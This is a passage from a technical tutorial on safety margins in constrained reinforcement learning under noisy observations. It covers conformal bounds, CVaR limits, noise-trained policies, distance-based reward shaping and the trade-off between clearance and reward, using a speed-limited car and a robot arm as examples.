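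Another approach starts from Cantelli's inequality, the general bound under which the car needed a clearance of 6.2σ. Policies built on it tend to stay far from the boundary, so *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) multiplies the back-off by a tuned factor between 0 and 1. For the car, a factor of 0.31 would reduce the clearance to the 1.96σ that suffices for normally distributed errors. The inequality no longer guarantees that the reduced back-off is large enough, so the designer has to test it.

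### Measuring how much to enlarge an obstacle

A designer can also measure the errors and enlarge the hazard to match. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, do this for a simulated vehicle that has to estimate its position and velocity from noisy position readings. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on future ones without assuming a distribution:

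1. Run the controller 500 times while recording the true state, and note the largest estimation error in each run.
2. Sort these 500 numbers. For 95 per cent confidence, take the 476th smallest as the error radius $r$. In their example it was 0.0742.
3. Let $l(x)$ be a safety function that is zero or positive wherever the state $x$ is safe. Replace it with its lowest value near the estimated state $\hat{x}$:

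$$\ell(\hat{x}) = \min_{\|e\| \le r} l(\hat{x} + e).$$

4. During operation, change the controller's action as little as possible while keeping $\ell$ from becoming negative.

If $l$ is the distance to an obstacle's edge, subtracting $r$ in step 3 is the same as making the obstacle larger by $r$. The obstacles in the example had a radius of 2, so they grew by less than 4 per cent. Jahanshahi and Chen also widen the radius slightly to cover the time between measurements.

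They prove that the true state then stays safe for a whole run with at least 95 per cent probability. The proof assumes that future runs come from the same process as the calibration runs, so a sensor that drifts after calibration would invalidate it. It also requires true states for calibration, and valid bounds on how fast the error can grow and how strongly it disturbs the estimator. The vehicle must start in a state from which the method can keep it safe. The 95 per cent is an average over runs, so the failure rate could be higher in some situations.

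In simulation, the vehicle was safe in more than 95 per cent of runs. Jahanshahi and Chen attribute the excess over 95 per cent to worst-case assumptions elsewhere in the method, which make the margin larger than necessary.

### Limiting the worst episodes

Instead of the mean cost, a designer can limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes. For an episode with total cost $C$, Sootla and colleagues give the definition

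$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\left(\nu + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[C-\nu]_+}{1-\alpha}\right).$$

With α at 0.9, CVaR is the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes. A car that speeds for 100 steps in one episode out of 20 has a mean cost of 5 but a CVaR of 50. To bring its CVaR down to 5, it would have to speed in only one episode out of 200, which lowers the mean cost to 0.5.

Constraining CVaR adds slack only if costs vary between episodes. Without wind, the car exceeds the speed limit for exactly 5 steps in every episode, so its mean cost and its CVaR are both 5. It can still drive at the limit for the other 195 steps, with no slack in the budget and no clearance below the speed limit.

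If violations occur independently, limiting the CVaR to 5 lowers the mean cost of the car in the wind to about 2.2 and widens its clearance from 1.96σ to 2.3σ. With the earlier speedometer error of 0.5σ, its mean cost rises to about 4, still within a budget of 5, whereas the car trained on the mean reaches 8. However, the worst tenth of episodes now cost nearly 8 on average, which exceeds the CVaR limit of 5.

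A limit of 2.2 on the mean cost would have given this car the same margin. The advantage of CVaR is that the margin adjusts to how much costs vary. A CVaR limit may also have helped the Clearpath Jackal described earlier, which was trained with one.

### Training with noisy observations

A policy can also learn to leave room for errors if they are present during training. Liu and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian policies with random observation errors as large as those in their tests. The table compares these policies with ordinary ones. Its last two columns give the highest of the average costs under the four kinds of chosen error that Liu and colleagues report for every task.

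| Task | Cost, random error: ordinary | Noise-trained | Change in reward without errors | Highest cost, chosen errors: ordinary | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 16.66 | 1.00 | −0.6% | 184 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 20.53 | 1.22 | −1.0% | 79 | 33 |
| Ant-Run | 2.24 | 1.98 | −0.7% | 121 | 81 |
| Car-Circle | 29.56 | 2.14 | −3.9% | 89 | 104 |
| Drone-Circle | 14.26 | 7.26 | +3.1% | 42 | 33 |
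| Ant-Circle | 4.86 | 3.68 | −25% | 81 | 55 |

Under random errors, noise training brought the average cost within the budget of 5 in three of the four tasks where ordinary policies had exceeded it. In Car-Run, it did this while reducing the reward by less than 1 per cent. A loss this small is plausible because, if the car closes a tenth of the perceived gap at each step, random errors of up to 0.05 require a clearance of only about 0.013, or 0.9 per cent of the speed limit.

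Chosen errors still kept noise-trained cars over the limit almost all the time, although these cars reacted less. Errors chosen to raise cost increased their reward by about 5 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for ordinary cars. Noise training therefore seems to have added some smoothness and a little clearance, but not enough to keep the cars below the limit.

Liu and colleagues also tried to add smoothness directly, by penalising the policy during training for any difference between its action probabilities with and without a harmful error. With errors chosen to raise cost, this penalty reduced the highest average cost in Car-Run from 184 to 3.3 and lowered reward by only 1.6 per cent. But the cost still reached 91 in Car-Circle, and the agents learned almost nothing in Ant-Circle. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the penalty pulls the policy's actions in high-reward states towards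 its actions in lower-reward ones, which stops it from exploring.

Training on observations altered to do the most harm lowered the reward earned when observations had no errors by 10 to 11 per cent in Car-Run and about 39 per cent in Car-Circle.

### Why the budget gets spent again

Training on a modelled error replaces one constrained problem with another. If ν is the modelled error, the task becomes

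$$\text{maximise } V_r(\pi \circ \nu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi \circ \nu) \le \kappa.$$

For a fixed ν, the argument about mixing two policies still works, because the agent can choose between them at random at the start of an episode whether or not its sensors are accurate. If a tempting policy exists in the new problem, the best policy therefore has a cost of exactly κ under the modelled error, though it has slack when observations are correct.

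Suppose the simple car trains with normally distributed speedometer errors of standard deviation σ and keeps a clearance of 1.96σ. Its cost under these errors is 5, the whole budget. If the real errors are twice as large, the violation rate rises to 16 per cent and the cost to about 33.

A policy that plans for the worst case up to some error size is still fragile to slightly larger errors. A car prepared for any error up to 0.05 would drive exactly 0.05 below the limit, except during its 5 fast steps. A constant error of 0.051 would then put it over the limit at every step.

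Trained policies stop somewhat short of this. In Car-Run, the noise-trained policies had a cost of 1.0, rather than 5, under the errors they had trained on. But the objective does not reward this slack, so a designer who wants protection against larger errors has to include them in the model or add extra clearance.

### Rewarding distance

Another option is to reward the agent for keeping its distance from obstacles. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that has to reach a goal behind two pillars. During training, each pillar has a radius of 30 millimetres. The policy receives the arm's position and velocity and the goal, but no information about the pillars, so it has to learn where they are from the rewards.

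With only a penalty for collisions, the reward is the same at any distance outside a pillar, while a longer path costs more. The arm learned to pass within 9.6 millimetres of the surface on average. Hao then added a penalty for being at a distance $d$ of less than 80 millimetres from a pillar:

$$1.5\left(\frac{80 - d}{80}\right)^2 \text{ per step.}$$

This penalty is about 1.2 per step at 9.6 millimetres, compared with 0.2 for a collision. With the penalty, the arm kept an average clearance of 47.9 millimetres.

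When Hao enlarged the pillars to a radius of 55 millimetres, the arm trained with the distance penalty still reached its goal without a collision in 89.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 9.5 per cent for the arm trained without it. At the original radius, the two arms did equally well, within statistical uncertainty. The penalty made the path about 19 per cent longer. In checks at the end of training, the arm with the penalty also reached its goal slightly less often, in 93.5 per cent of episodes compared with 99.0 per cent, mostly because it missed goals at the far edge of the area.

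Larger collision penalties did not have the same effect. With a penalty 25 times as large, the average clearance was 9.9 millimetres, and only one of ten training runs still succeeded at least half the time with the largest pillars. With a penalty 50 times as large, the average clearance was 17.3 millimetres, and only two of ten runs did. This matters for Lagrangian methods because raising λ also raises the collision penalty. Hao did not test these methods, but notes that they limit expected cost without prescribing a clearance, and suggests combining them with a cost that depends on distance.

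Because the policy can't sense the pillars, it follows the same path whatever their size, and each extra millimetre of radius removes a millimetre of clearance. A pillar with a radius 25 millimetres larger than expected resembles a constant error of 25 millimetres in the perceived distance. The experiment shows that clearance protects against a misjudged boundary. It did not add errors to the arm's own position readings, so it doesn't show that the policy would handle a faulty sensor.

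### When the cost is measured with noise

Some margins protect against errors in the measured cost. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, train with many simulated environments at once, each of which supplies a short stretch of an episode. They tighten the limit by two allowances:

$$\text{estimated cost} + \beta + b \le \kappa.$$

The allowance β covers chance variation in the sample, and the allowance $b$ covers the mismatch that arises because earlier policies partly determined the states where the stretches begin. If both allowances are valid and the condition holds, the true cost is within the budget with a chosen probability.

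The slack β depends strongly on the number of environments. Suppose the estimates from single environments have a standard deviation of 20 and can range from 0 to 1,000. For 95 per cent confidence, β is about 3 with 4,096 environments, a modest reduction in a limit of 25. With 20 environments, β is about 465, so no policy could meet the condition. The slack shrinks as data accumulates, and it does not allow for a sensor that fails after training.

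Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, proves that noisy cost measurements have a price that no algorithm can avoid. In one construction, a learner chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1 in each of $T$ rounds and earns $x$. It then receives a report of how far $x$ was above or below a limit. There are two possible worlds:

- The limit is always 0.5, but each report is wrong by θ in a random direction.
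- The reports are exact, but the limit itself moves by θ in a random direction each round.

The reports look the same in both worlds. In the first, staying below 0.5 gives up reward with no benefit, while in the second, any choice above 0.5 − θ breaks the limit at least half the time. Aggarwal shows that in at least one of these worlds, every learner must either lose at least θT/3 in expected reward or incur at least that much total violation. With θ = 0.1 and T = 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 333.

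The result is milder if underspending in one round can offset overspending in another. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, any algorithm that keeps its lost reward to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ must, in the worst case, overspend by at least the order of $\sigma\sqrt{T \log T}$. This lower bound grows more slowly than $T$, so the average overspend per round can still shrink to zero.

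These bounds apply to noise in the reported value of the constraint, which is a different error from a faulty speedometer. Aggarwal's learner has no state to misread, and it observes its own actions exactly. For the car, this would be like training with an unreliable count of its speeding violations. We therefore can't use the bounds to work out how much clearance the car needs.

### Is a margin too cautious?

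The objection to all these remedies is that a margin lowers reward in every episode, while serious errors may be rare. Excessive caution is a real problem. In training with a cost limit of zero, *SB-TRPO* measured the angle between CPO's updates and the direction that raises reward fastest. It was mostly around 90 degrees or more, so at best the updates barely improved reward.

Whether a margin is worth its price depends on how bad a violation is. Measure the simple car's speed as a fraction of the limit, so that a step at the limit earns a reward of 1, and let each violation do as much harm as losing $w$ such steps. With normally distributed speed errors, a clearance of $m$ costs $m$ in reward per step and leaves an expected harm of $w\,\Phi(-m/\sigma)$. The total is lowest where

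$$\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) = \frac{\sigma}{w}.$$

If σ is 0.01, the best clearance is 1.7σ when $w$ is 0.1, 2.7σ when $w$ is 1 and 3.5σ when $w$ is 10. Two people who disagree by a factor of 100 about how harmful a violation is would therefore choose clearances that differ by less than 2 per cent of the car's speed, and both would drive below the limit.

This trade is favourable only if errors are small and rarely extreme, and if the agent can avoid the hazard by slowing down slightly. The objection is stronger where keeping clearance rules out whole routes. At the training radius, the gap between Hao's pillars was about 64 millimetres, so an arm that kept 48 millimetres from both had to go around them. Larger margins could make some goals unreachable.

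Better sensors reduce both the risk of exceeding the limit and the performance lost to the margin. Skogestad calls this approach "squeeze and shift", which means first reducing the variation and then moving the operating point closer to the limit. In the chemical plant, halving the control error from 2 percentage points to 1 would lower the target purity from 98 per cent to 97. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, applies the same principle to a plant's bottleneck, where tight control minimizes the back-off. For the car with a $w$ of 1, halving σ would reduce the best clearance from 2.7 to 1.5 per cent of the speed limit.
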